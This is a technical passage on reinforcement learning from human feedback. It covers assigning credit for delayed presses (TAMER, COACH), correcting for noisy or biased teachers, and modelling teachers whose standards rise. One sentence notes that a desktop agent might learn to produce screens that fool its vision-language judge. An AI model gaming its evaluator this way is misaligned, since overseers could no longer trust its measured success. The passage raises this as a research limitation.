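Q(swerve) = γ⁶[λ⁶ × 1 + (1 − λ⁶) × 0.5] ≈ 0.64

The ranking of the two moves is now right, but the gap between their values is about half what it should be. Setting γ and λ to 1 would restore the whole gap, but the robot could then get stuck in any loop with a positive total reward. Each press would also correct every earlier move of the run equally, so the learner would need many runs to tell those moves apart.

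### Dividing one press among several moves

Knox and Stone designed TAMER to treat the delay as a matter of probability. The program assumes that each press is about a single action, and gives every recent action a credit equal to the probability that it was the one. If f is the probability density of the teacher's delay, an action that lasted from b to a seconds before the press gets

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b

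Suppose every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely. The swerve lasted from 0.7 to 0.6 seconds before the press, so it gets 0.1/0.6, or a sixth, of the credit. Five neighbouring moves also get a sixth each, and the two latest moves get nothing. For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. A press at the end of a move then gives 25 per cent of the credit to the second most recent move and 37.5 per cent to each of the two before it.

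TAMER next adds up its predicted rewards for these moves, weighted by credit, and compares the sum with the press, h:

error = h − Σ cᵢR̂(sᵢ,aᵢ)

The program changes each prediction by the step size times the error times that move's credit. With a step size of 0.5 and all predictions at 0, the first "good" raises the predictions for all six moves by 0.083. If the teacher later praises another swerve among five unfamiliar moves, the prediction for swerving reaches about 0.165, while the five new ones rise only to 0.082. Swerving has the higher prediction because it is the only move that came before both presses. If the same moves always came in the same order, the program could not distinguish them.

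*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls this version "individual reward" and describes another, "aggregate reward", which labels each action separately with the sum of all recent presses, each multiplied by the action's credit. One "good" would label the swerve 0.17, and a straight move that regularly follows it would get the same label every time. Rapid presses add up to a larger label.

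MacGlashan and colleagues used the aggregate version when they compared TAMER with COACH on the TurtleBot. They spread the feedback from each press evenly over the decisions made 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, which numbered about 18.

### Shifting the press back

COACH uses a fixed offset to account for the fastest human reactions. MacGlashan and colleagues set it to d = 6 decisions, or 0.198 seconds, on the TurtleBot. At each step, the program adds the decision from six steps ago to the trace, so the latest six decisions get no credit. The trace accounts for slower reactions by keeping older decisions, whose weight is multiplied by 0.95 at each step. An action taken 0.8 seconds before the feedback therefore has 40 per cent of the weight of one taken 0.2 seconds before.

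The teacher could also choose a second trace by giving a special press worth +4. This trace faded by a factor of 0.9999 per decision and took almost four minutes to halve, while presses worth +1 or −1 used the 0.95 trace. MacGlashan and colleagues lured the robot to a cylinder with a ball, then gave a single +4 to reward it for turning toward the cylinder, driving up to it and stopping. The robot then did this without the ball. TAMER did not learn from the same lesson, because it can't reward a long stretch of behaviour at once. The long trace makes exact timing unimportant, but a decision from a minute earlier still gets 83 per cent of the full weight, so the teacher has to be happy with nearly everything the robot did in that minute.

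The hallway robot acts about a third as often as the TurtleBot. Converted to its moves, COACH's settings become an offset of two and a trace factor of about 0.86. The teacher's one press would then divide as follows:

| Method | Swerve | Later moves | Earlier moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace alone, γλ = 0.9 | 5% | 47% | 48% |
| Equal credit over 0.2 to 0.8 seconds | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| COACH's offset and trace | 8% | 46% | 46% |
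| Same trace, offset of six moves | 14% | 0% | 86% |
| Offset of six moves, no trace | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is ideal only if the teacher always takes the same time to respond. If the next press comes three moves after the action it judges, an offset of six puts all of its credit on a move three before the right one.

A SARSA learner can also use an offset, by holding each move in memory until its reward arrives. When a reward r comes in at step t with a delay of k steps, the error becomes

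δ = r + γQ(sₜ₋ₖ₊₁,aₜ₋ₖ₊₁) − Q(sₜ₋ₖ,aₜ₋ₖ)

and the program corrects the estimate for the move made k steps ago. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this repair with Q-learning. Two simulated agents had to reach their targets on a grid, with a reward of −1 per step and +10 at the end, and every reward came a fixed number of steps late. Learners that held their moves in memory did as well as learners that received each reward immediately, although both still observed the grid with a delay.

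Learners that used each reward as it came did much worse, partly because each attempt ended before its last rewards arrived, so they never received the +10. A human teacher's praise for reaching the door would also come just after the session ends, so the program should keep accepting feedback for at least another 0.8 seconds.

The repair is not quite complete for SARSA. By the time the program makes the correction, its estimates have changed, but the formula still uses a next action chosen with the old estimates. Sintes and colleagues show that this introduces a bias that grows with the delay. They consider it negligible for a lookup table with sparse updates but a serious problem for learners that approximate their values, and leave it to later work.

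### Waiting for the teacher, or learning the delay

The surest way to match feedback to the right action is to pause after each action. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a system that does this to give the user time to respond. If the hallway robot paused after its swerve, all the credit would go to the swerve.

Pausing for feedback lengthens training. The TurtleBot learned each behaviour in under two minutes, making at most about 3,600 decisions. A pause of 0.8 seconds after each decision would add as much as 48 minutes. Knox and Stone also point out that slowing a simulation can change the character of the task, and that a helicopter in flight can't pause for feedback. Pausing suits tasks with few decisions, or a robot that stops only when it changes what it is doing.

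*A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) describes a fixed delay setting as the common solution to delayed feedback, and cites work by Warnell and others that obtains a distribution of delays for the human teachers. A simple way for a program to learn how long its own teacher takes would be to show the teacher a few obvious successes and failures before training and time the responses.

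It is unclear how accurate the assumed distribution of delays has to be. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that Warnell and others found that small changes in the assumed delays could greatly affect Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER. But the simulated learner in *DQN-TAMER* (2018) still succeeded when the assumed delays were wrong, although ignoring the delay could make feedback harmful. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* says that designers often assume that all delays up to the average reaction time are equally likely, and that the best choice of distribution remains largely unexplored.

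The program can also use its existing estimates of the teacher's preferences to assign credit. Suppose six moves are equally likely, on timing alone, to have prompted some praise, but the program estimates that this teacher would praise a swerve with probability 0.9 and each of the other five moves with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives the swerve 0.9/(0.9 + 5 × 0.1) = 64 per cent of the credit instead of 17. However, the program may credit new praise to whatever it already rates highly, so a move it overrated early on can get credit for praise meant for other moves.

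### One score for a whole episode

A teacher who waits until the end of an episode can judge both the individual moves and the result. They can also see that the robot has been pacing back and forth and give it a low score, but the score doesn't show which moves were responsible.

Reward redistribution replaces an episode's single score with a reward for each move, and the rewards add up to the score. The simplest method divides the score equally. If the teacher gives 2 for an episode of four moves, each move gets 0.5, even if it was a mistake. To divide the score more accurately, the program has to compare episodes. Suppose the robot swerved in one episode and scored 3, but clipped the vase in another and scored 1. If the episodes were otherwise identical, the difference of 2 is due to that choice.

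When the discount factor γ is 1, redistributing reward within an episode doesn't change which behaviour is best, because every episode keeps the same total. When γ is lower, it can, because moving a reward to an earlier step makes it count for more.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to training language models. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a reward model trained on human comparisons scores only the finished answer. The method divides that score among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much each token contributes to the reward model's internal summary of the answer. This made training faster and more stable, with almost no extra computation. However, a token can get a large weight without having caused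 the high score, so the method can credit the wrong tokens.

Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, learned from the episode's score without dividing it among moves in advance. The teacher gives a whole number from 0 to K − 1. The program describes each episode by a list of features, φ, and assumes that the probability of score i is

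P(score = i) = exp(wᵢ·φ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·φ)

The algorithm finds the feature weights w that best fit the scores so far. It then adds an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as it sees more episodes, and looks for the policy with the highest expected score. Because the features describe the whole episode, the score can depend on a combination of events, such as collecting every coin before reaching the goal.

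Elahi and colleagues proved that, over N episodes, the total score lost by not knowing the best policy grows roughly as √N, so the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The proof assumes that the learner already knows how its actions change the state.

The researchers tested the method on an 8 × 8 grid where an agent had to collect three coins, avoid a danger cell and reach a goal within 50 moves. The agent learned from a simulated teacher's scores, which had four or six levels. Replacing some scores with random ones slowed learning, and replacing more slowed it further. The experiments ran for 6,000 episodes. A person who took five seconds to score each episode would need more than eight hours, even though the method used only seven features, which the researchers had chosen to fit the task.

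### Late rewards that still carry a label

Several recent proofs show how TD learning copes with delay, but they assume that the program knows which action each reward belongs to. Adibi, Dal Fabbro and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Delayed Updates*, studied learners that compute their estimates from a set of weights, θ, and apply each correction some steps late:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αg(θₜ₋τ, oₜ₋τ)

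Here o contains a state, the reward that followed it and the next state, and g is the correction computed from them τ steps ago. Adibi and colleagues proved that after T steps the average squared error is at most proportional to

exp(−2αμT) + αL²(τ_mix + τ_max)/μ

where μ and L are constants that depend on the problem, and τ_max is the longest delay. The mixing time, τ_mix, is roughly how long it takes for the learner's starting point to stop mattering. The first term vanishes with training. The second remains and grows in a straight line with the delay. If the mixing time is 20 steps, a rise in the delay from 6 to 24 steps increases this term by 69 per cent.

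Reducing the step size by 41 per cent would cancel the increase, but the learner would need more steps. Once the delay exceeds the mixing time, the guaranteed training time grows in proportion to the delay, and Adibi and colleagues show that no better general guarantee is possible. They also propose skipping any correction if the weights have changed too much since the program computed it. Learning speed then depends on the average delay rather than the longest delay, which would help if a few corrections came very late.

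*Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Multi-Agent TD Learning* (Dal Fabbro, Adibi and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to N learners that send late corrections to a shared server. The remaining error again grows with the sum of the mixing time and the longest delay, but its main part shrinks by a factor of N.

These bounds don't cover a press that the program credits to the wrong action. A smaller step size reduces the error caused by late corrections, but in the hallway it would leave the value of driving straight at 0.5. The bounds become relevant once an offset or a pause has matched each press to its action. Even then, the TD results assume a fixed policy, whereas a SARSA learner changes its policy as it trains.

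### Late rewards without a label

According to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), no research in the field had yet considered clear rewards for individual steps that arrive late and without any indication of which step they belong to. The paper treats a single score at the end of an episode as one form of the same problem.

*Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2023) solves part of this problem. In its model, the reward for an action can arrive in pieces over time. The learner sees how much reward has just arrived for each state, but not which of its past actions in that state produced it. A teacher could provide this information by tapping a place on a map instead of pressing a single button.

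Their method divides training into periods and takes the same action every time it visits a given state within a period. Most of the reward that arrives for a state then belongs to its current action. Some is left over from the previous period, but this matters less as the number of visits grows. The total reward lost through not knowing the best policy is at most about

DS√(AT) + d(SA)³

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of steps, and D measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. The delay, d, appears only in the second term, which doesn't grow with T except for logarithmic factors. In a very long run the delay therefore costs almost nothing per step.

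A teaching session is too short to benefit from this guarantee. For a grid of 30 cells with four moves and a delay of six steps, the guarantee's second term is 6 × 120³, or about 10 million. Rewards in this model average at most 1 per step, so even without the guarantee a learner could lose no more than about 450 in a session of 450 moves. Mondal and Aggarwal did not solve the case in which the learner sees only one total for all states, which they call notoriously difficult to analyse. An ordinary "good" button gives this kind of total, so the learner has no comparable guarantee without some knowledge of the teacher's reaction time.

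## Learning from feedback that contradicts itself

Even when the program attaches every button press to the right action, the presses may contradict each other. For example, a robot may receive praise for a turn on Monday and punishment for the same turn on Tuesday. Apart from standards that rise as the robot improves, there are three common causes. The teacher may press the wrong button (a slip). The teacher may misunderstand part of the task and give the same wrong feedback there every time (a bias). Or the feedback may come from two people who want different things.

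### What slips do to an estimate

Suppose a teacher responds to every move with "good" (+1) or "bad" (−1) and hits the wrong button with probability ε. For a move that deserves "good", the average signal is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (−1) = 1 − 2ε

and for a move that deserves "bad" it is −(1 − 2ε). Slips therefore pull all the averages toward zero by the same factor. The ranking survives until ε reaches 0.5, where the presses carry no information.

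Slips also keep the estimate moving. The signal for either move has a variance of σ² = 1 − (1 − 2ε)² = 4ε(1 − ε). With γ = 0, each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old estimate and adds a share α of a new signal. Once the estimate has settled into its usual range, its variance V no longer changes from one update to the next, so

V = (1 − α)²V + α²σ², which gives V = σ² × α/(2 − α)

With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.2, the two estimates average 0.6 and −0.6. The signal's variance is 0.64 and V is 0.071, so each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.27. The averages are 1.2 apart, so if the robot keeps updating both estimates, the wrong move ranks higher less than 1 per cent of the time.

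Closer moves are harder to separate. Suppose the teacher always approves of a short route and approves of a longer one nine times in ten, depending on how smoothly the robot takes it. Without slips, the estimates would average 1 and 0.8, and the longer route could never overtake. With ε = 0.2 they average 0.6 and 0.48, and the ranking is often wrong:

| Step size α | Standard deviation, short route | Time the longer route ranks higher | Visits to move halfway to a new average |
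|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 38% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 26% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 8% | 69 |

A smaller step size averages over more presses but adapts more slowly when the teacher changes their mind. If the step size shrinks as 1/n, the estimate becomes a plain average of all n presses and its error keeps falling. Even then, each route needs about 390 presses, more than a short teaching session can supply, before the gap of 0.12 is twice the standard deviation of the difference.

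A learner that updates only the moves it takes can do worse than these figures. If the good route has an estimate of 0.6, three mistaken "bad" presses in a row lower it to −0.18, which is below the estimate of 0 for an untried move. The robot then avoids the good route until it explores.

### How much inconsistency learners tolerate

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, measured the cost of slips in two simulated tasks, sorting objects and finding the way through a maze. Their learner kept a preference for each action in each state, raised it by 0.1 after positive feedback and lowered it by 0.1 after negative feedback. A simulated teacher responded to every move. The table gives the number of steps within which 99 per cent of 1,000 sessions had learned the task:

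| Wrong feedback | Sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | never | never |

The steep rise is expected from the formulas above. The number of presses needed to tell a good move from a bad one grows with the variance divided by the squared average, 4ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)². That ratio is 0.56 at an error rate of 10 per cent and 5.25 at 30 per cent, about nine times as high. The measured times rose by a factor of 4.6 in sorting and 6.5 in the maze.

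Adding a programmed task reward hardly helped, because the teacher's constant feedback outweighed it. Adding gestures that indicated the next action helped a lot, although the robot had to learn what each gesture meant. With gestures, and with 30 per cent of the feedback wrong, sorting took 643 steps and the maze took 135. The gestures themselves were correct in this test, and each one let the robot pool the feedback from every state where the teacher had used it.

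Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, compared the effects of more frequent and more consistent advice. Groups of 100 SARSA learners practised wiping a table in simulation. They received a programmed reward, and a trained program advised them on their next action instead of judging the last one. When it advised on a quarter of the moves and 75 or 80 per cent of the advice was right, the learners did about as well as they would have without it. When 95 per cent was right, they did about as well as with perfect advice. Giving advice more often added little, and it slightly reduced the reward when 75 per cent of the advice was right.

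In this task a single wrong move, such as reaching for the cup while holding the sponge, could end the attempt with a penalty. If a learner follows five pieces of advice in an attempt, the chance that all five are right is 24 per cent at a consistency of 0.75 and 77 per cent at 0.95. These thresholds probably don't carry over to human reward, because a wrong reward after an action does less damage than a wrong instruction before it.

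Inconsistent feedback might also undo training that has already succeeded. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011), a user trained a simulated prosthetic arm with key presses worth 0.5 or −0.5. The controller drew each joint's speed from a bell curve and learned the curve's centre and width. As the TD errors shrank, the width for the resting position fell from 1,023 to less than 1, and the arm moved more precisely.

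If the arm moves much as usual but the reward is lower than predicted, the same rule widens the curve again, and the arm's movements become more varied. This helps when the user wants something new. Pilarski and colleagues warned that a long period of inconsistent feedback could have the same effect and spoil a good policy. They did not test this, and their muscle recordings came from one able-bodied person.

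### Counting labels instead of adding up rewards

A learner can also allow for slips by treating each press as a possibly mistaken label of which action is right. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the formula that Kessler Faulkner's cup-pushing robot later used to combine praise with a task reward. The formula depends on the teacher's consistency, C, the probability that any one label is correct.

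Suppose an action has received m "right" labels and n "wrong" ones. If the action is right, the probability of those labels is Cᵐ(1 − C)ⁿ. If it is wrong, the probability is (1 − C)ᵐCⁿ. When both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule and some cancelling leave only the difference Δ = m − n:

P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 3, this is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 0.985. Each extra "right" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" divides them by 4, so one mistaken label cancels one correct label. If the teacher considers only one action right in each state, labels for the other actions also count, and the score for action a becomes C^Δₐ(1 − C)^S, where S is the sum of Δ over the other actions.

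The learner uses these scores to adjust its choice of action, as the cup-pushing robot did, and the labels never enter the value estimates. Bootstrapping therefore can't spread the error from a mistaken label to earlier states, and the learner gains nothing by repeating a loop of actions to collect praise.

Griffith and colleagues compared this method with reward shaping, which adds the feedback to the task's reward, in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They used a simulated teacher and averaged 500 runs of 300 episodes. In the table, 0 means no better than learning without a teacher and 1 is the largest possible improvement:

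| Simulated teacher | Policy shaping, Pac-Man | Reward shaping, Pac-Man | Policy shaping, Frogger | Reward shaping, Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every move, always right | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Labels one move in ten, always right | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Labels half the moves, 80% right | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Labels every move, 55% right | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0 |

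The last row shows the main benefit of policy shaping, which gave nearly random labels almost no weight. In Pac-Man, such labels made the reward-shaping learner much worse than one with no teacher. With infrequent or inconsistent feedback, reward shaping could also send the Frogger character into endless loops. The comparison somewhat favours policy shaping, because it received the true value of C, while the researchers had tuned reward shaping for perfect feedback and did not retune it.

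These results came from simulated teachers, but *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that Cederborg and others validated the method with people in 2015.

### When the program trusts the teacher too much

Setting C too high makes the learner overconfident. If a teacher's labels are right 60 per cent of the time, an action with Δ = 3 is right with probability 0.77, but a program that assumes C = 0.95 computes 0.9999. The program will then almost never try the alternatives, so the mistake can last.

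Griffith and colleagues tested wrong settings of C, the learner's estimate of how often the teacher is right, with a teacher who labelled half the moves and was right 80 per cent of the time. With C = 0.55, the learner wasted most of the feedback. With C = 1, it learned faster than with the true value of 0.8 in both games, perhaps because there were enough correct labels to outweigh the errors. They still warned that an overestimate can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare, and recommended a value only slightly above the true one.

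The program can instead estimate C as it learns. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, alternate between two calculations. Using the current C, the labels and what the learner knows from the task's reward, the program computes the probability P that an action is right. It then updates C to the share of labels that were probably correct:

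C = (P × "right" labels + (1 − P) × "wrong" labels) / all labels

For example, if the action is right with probability 0.9 and has eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, C becomes (7.2 + 0.2)/10 = 0.74. The program repeats the two steps and averages C over the states it visits.

In a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose consistency (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the learner's estimates of C all converged to the true values. This learner did better than one with C fixed at 0.8 for everyone. A trainer with a consistency of 0.2 was as useful as one with 0.8, because the learner can reverse feedback it estimates to be wrong four times in five. With C fixed at 0.8, the same trainer did severe harm. The learner needs the task's reward to estimate C correctly, because the labels alone can't distinguish a trainer who is usually wrong from one who is usually right about a different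 goal.

### Filtering wrong labels and correcting for them

Another approach removes suspect labels before they reach the learner. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) adds such a filter to a method that learns from approval and disapproval. With the filter, the method learned in three test domains when up to 40 per cent of the feedback was wrong.

At that error rate, a program needs many labels to tell which ones are wrong. The majority of five labels on a move is right 68 per cent of the time, and the majority of 51 is right 93 per cent of the time. Few teachers will label one move 51 times, so a practical filter has to pool labels from similar moves. Any filter that looks for disagreement can miss a bias, because the wrong labels agree with each other.

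If the designer knows the error rates, the program can correct the average without identifying any particular mistake. This matters most when the errors are lopsided. Suppose a teacher says "good" to 30 per cent of bad moves but says "bad" to only 5 per cent of good ones. The average signal for a move that deserves r, either +1 or −1, is

0.65r + 0.25

The 0.25 is a bonus on every move, so it rewards a learner for prolonging the episode, as a generous teacher does. Subtracting 0.25 from each signal removes the bonus, and dividing the result by 0.65 restores the scale. "Good" then counts as 1.15 and "bad" as −1.92, and the averages return to 1 and −1.

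With more than two possible signals, the designer needs an error matrix, which lists the probability cᵢⱼ that the program receives signal j when the teacher should have given signal i. The corrected values r̂ⱼ are those that satisfy

Σⱼ cᵢⱼr̂ⱼ = rᵢ for every i

where rᵢ is the reward that signal i should carry. The equations have a unique solution if the matrix is invertible. If the signals carry almost no information, the corrected values become enormous.

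The correction does not make the estimates more stable. For the teacher who errs equally often in both directions at ε = 0.2, it turns every ±1 into ±1.67. This returns the averages to ±1, but their standard deviation grows by the same factor, from 0.27 to 0.44, so two moves with close values swap rank as often as before.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trace this method to a 2020 paper by Wang and others, and cite work from 2025 by Cai and others that applied similar corrections to noisy automatic verifiers. Sumyk and Kosovan themselves trained agents that operate desktop software. A vision-language model looked at the final screenshot and the instruction, and returned 1 if the task seemed complete and 0 if not. The correction for such a judge is

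r̂ = (judgment − e₋)/(1 − e₊ − e₋)

where e₋ is the share of failures it passes and e₊ the share of successes it rejects. They measured both rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux, using a third of their 7,560 tasks, with known outcomes, and trained on the rest.

A separate agent was trained with the corrected reward for each operating system. Training raised the share of tasks completed from 8.4 to 20.3 per cent on a macOS benchmark, from 33.1 to 44.2 per cent on Windows and from 28.3 to 43.2 per cent on Linux. On average, these agents' success rates were 5.1 percentage points higher than those from training on the raw judgments.

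A designer could similarly measure a human teacher's error rates by asking for feedback on recorded moves whose correct labels are known. But the correction assumes that these rates stay the same during training. If an agent learns to produce screens that fool the judge, the judge will pass a larger share of failures and the old correction will be too weak.

### Why more feedback does not cure a bias

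A robot arm jams when it reaches too far, but its teacher, not knowing this, praises the long reach nine times in ten. The average signal is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although the reach should score −1. Averaging corrects for slips because they fall on both sides of the right answer in the same proportion everywhere. This teacher's errors mostly favor the long reach, so more feedback only makes the wrong estimate more precise, as with the late presses in the hallway.

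A single value for the teacher's reliability doesn't solve this either. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that advice can be wrong in some states and useful in others. Suppose a teacher is right 95 per cent of the time in nine states out of ten, and 10 per cent of the time in the tenth. The teacher's overall consistency is 0.865. If an action in the tenth state has three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, a program using this overall figure calculates a 99.6 per cent chance that the action is right, when it is almost certainly wrong.

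Skilled teachers can have such blind spots. Of the programs Cruz and colleagues considered as teachers, the one that earned the most reward had nearly always cleaned the table by the shorter of two routes. It had never visited some of the other states, so it could not give useful advice about them. Learners did better with a teacher that had earned less reward but practised both routes.

To detect a bias, the program needs evidence that does not come from the biased teacher. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), use a programmed reward that is correct but sparse. Their algorithm, REPaIR, records the total reward of each episode, and for each combination of state, action and feedback it remembers the best total so far. Its trust in praise is

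(best total for this combination − lowest best total) / (highest best total − lowest best total)

and its trust in punishment is 1 minus this. If trust is high, the program keeps the feedback. If trust is very low, it reverses the feedback, and in between it ignores it. If the teacher punishes a move that later turns up in the best episode of all, trust in that punishment falls to 0 and the "bad" becomes a "good".

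Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two methods that combine TAMER with a task reward. They tested it in a simulation where a robot had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, using six levels of feedback quality that ranged from correct in no states to correct in all of them. They compared each combination with the original method run at about ten fixed levels of trust. With policy shaping, REPaIR matched or beat more than half of these trust settings at all six levels of feedback quality, and with each TAMER method at five of the six.

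REPaIR is better at detecting disastrous moves than pointless ones, because a pointless move can also occur in a good episode. It also can't help a learner whose only reward is the teacher's approval. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, without additional information, a learner can't recover from a corrupted reward signal.

### When teachers want different things

Feedback from several people can help resolve contradictions. If three people share a goal and each is right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. But if they have different goals, their labels can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake.

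Repeated labels help to distinguish slips from differences in goals. With an error rate of 0.2, two labels for the same move differ with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, whether they come from one teacher or from two who share a goal. If each teacher contradicts themselves 32 per cent of the time but the two contradict each other 60 per cent of the time, slips can't explain the difference. This test would not detect a mistake that both teachers share.

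Averaging feedback from teachers who disagree can produce behaviour that neither asked for. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a door at each end, the session ends when it leaves by either door, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Ann presses "good" for every step to the right and Ben for every step to the left. Either teacher alone would get the robot through their door, because going through is worth 1 and turning back just before it is worth 0.67. Together, they reward every step in both directions. If the program averages their signals, counting "good" as 1 and silence as 0, each step earns 0.5. Leaving by a door is then worth 0.5 and pacing for ever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, so the robot never leaves.

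If Ann and Ben also punish steps in the wrong direction, their signals cancel, every estimate goes to 0, and slips determine where the robot goes. With steering advice, the average can be worse than either suggestion. If one person says to pass a vase 30 degrees to the left and the other says 30 degrees to the right, the average is straight ahead, into the vase.

An average is a reasonable compromise when the signals measure how much each person likes the outcome, on comparable scales. Ann's presses instead indicate which step fits her plan, and combining half of her plan with half of Ben's may not produce a coherent plan. If the program skips silent steps, the average also gives more influence to whoever presses more often.

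Some differences between teachers reflect only how generous they are, and the program can remove these by subtracting each person's average from their signals. If Ann's signals average 0.6 and Ben's average −0.2, a "good" (+1) counts as 0.4 from Ann and 1.2 from Ben. This is a mistake if Ann was more positive because she happened to watch the robot's better sessions. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes a similar method in a prototype that learns to write social media posts, which scores the response to a post relative to the responses the same user's recent posts received.

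Methods that estimate reliability can mistake an honest disagreement for an error. Yamagata and colleagues assume that each state has one right action. If the task's reward is higher for Ann's door, Ben's estimated consistency can fall below 0.5, and the program will then count his praise for a move as evidence against that move.

Feedback can also mislead a learner when two moves are equally good. Many places in Najar and colleagues' maze had two best moves. When the robot learned from the task's reward and received gestures in only 30 per cent of places, it sometimes settled on one best move while the teacher was indicating the other, and so learned the wrong meaning for the gesture. It needed about 99,000 steps, compared with 25,000 without gestures, and 74 of 1,000 sessions never succeeded. In a simpler maze with one best move per place, the gestures did no harm.

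The program can avoid mixing incompatible plans by keeping separate estimates for each teacher, as Cobot did for the people in its chat world. This works when the robot serves one person at a time. When Ann and Ben are both waiting at their doors, someone still has to decide whose estimates the robot should use.

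## Modelling a teacher whose standards move

Contradictory feedback can also come from one careful teacher. A teacher who praised a robot's clumsy turn last week may punish the same turn today, because the robot has since learned to turn well or because the teacher now wants it to go another way. A program that averages the two responses treats the difference between them as noise, but one that models how the teacher's standards change can learn from both.

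### The same step after different histories

MacGlashan and colleagues designed their dog-training study to isolate the effect of a learner's past behaviour. They recruited people online to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Each person read that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples of behaviour at that level.

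The dog then walked to the goal three times. On the first two walks, bad dogs cut straight across the green tiles, alright dogs made a long detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest safe route. On the third walk, every dog made the long detour, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared responses to the first step of that walk, on a scale from −50 to 50:

| First two walks | Mean response | Median response |
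|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Responses varied widely within each group, and only the group with the formerly bad dog differed reliably from the other two. The study found no sign that people judged a dog that got worse more harshly than one that stayed the same.

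*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports similar variation in longer sessions. Fifty people gave feedback on agents in three games, and nearly identical stretches of behaviour drew very different feedback at different times. The paper treats this as inconsistency. Moving standards could explain some of it, but the comparison doesn't separate them from carelessness.

### The advantage as a model of rising standards

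Behaviour-modification handbooks teach three ways to make feedback depend on the learner's progress. With diminishing returns, the trainer praises a good action less as the learner adopts it. With differential feedback, the trainer gives larger rewards for larger improvements. The trainer can also praise a mediocre action while it is better than what the learner usually does, and punish it later. MacGlashan and colleagues call this third method policy shaping, but it is unrelated to the algorithm of that name.

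The advantage reproduces all three habits. Its formula is

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) = Σ π(s,b)Q(s,b), summed over all actions b

Here π(s,b) is the probability that the learner takes action b, and Q is the true value under its current policy. Suppose a robot can bump into a vase, squeeze past it or steer wide, and these actions are worth 1, 3 and 4. The robot behaves equally well afterwards in each case, so the three values stay fixed while its habits change:

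| What the robot usually does | V | A(bump) | A(squeeze) | A(steer wide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumps the vase 90% of the time, 5% for each other action | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Squeezes past 90% of the time | 2.95 | −1.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Steers wide 90% of the time | 3.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Always steers wide | 4 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

Praise for steering wide falls from 2.75 to 0 as the robot adopts it. In every row, a better action earns more than a worse one, in proportion to how much better it is. Squeezing past earns praise from a teacher used to seeing collisions and punishment from one used to seeing the robot steer wide.

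The dog study only partly fits this model. The model predicts the change of sign, but if feedback were exactly the advantage, people whose dog had already made the detour twice should have averaged about 0 for a third detour, and they averaged −18.3. These teachers seem to have set their baseline above what the dog usually did, perhaps because they were comparing it with the shortest route as well as with its own past behaviour.

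### What happens when a value learner treats the advantage as reward

Suppose the vase robot runs SARSA with γ = 0 and α = 0.2, and the teacher's feedback equals the advantage. While the robot is still bumping into the vase on nearly every attempt, it squeezes past three times and receives feedback of 1.75 each time, which raises its estimate for squeezing past to 0.85. It then discovers steering wide, and praise raises its estimate for steering wide to 2.

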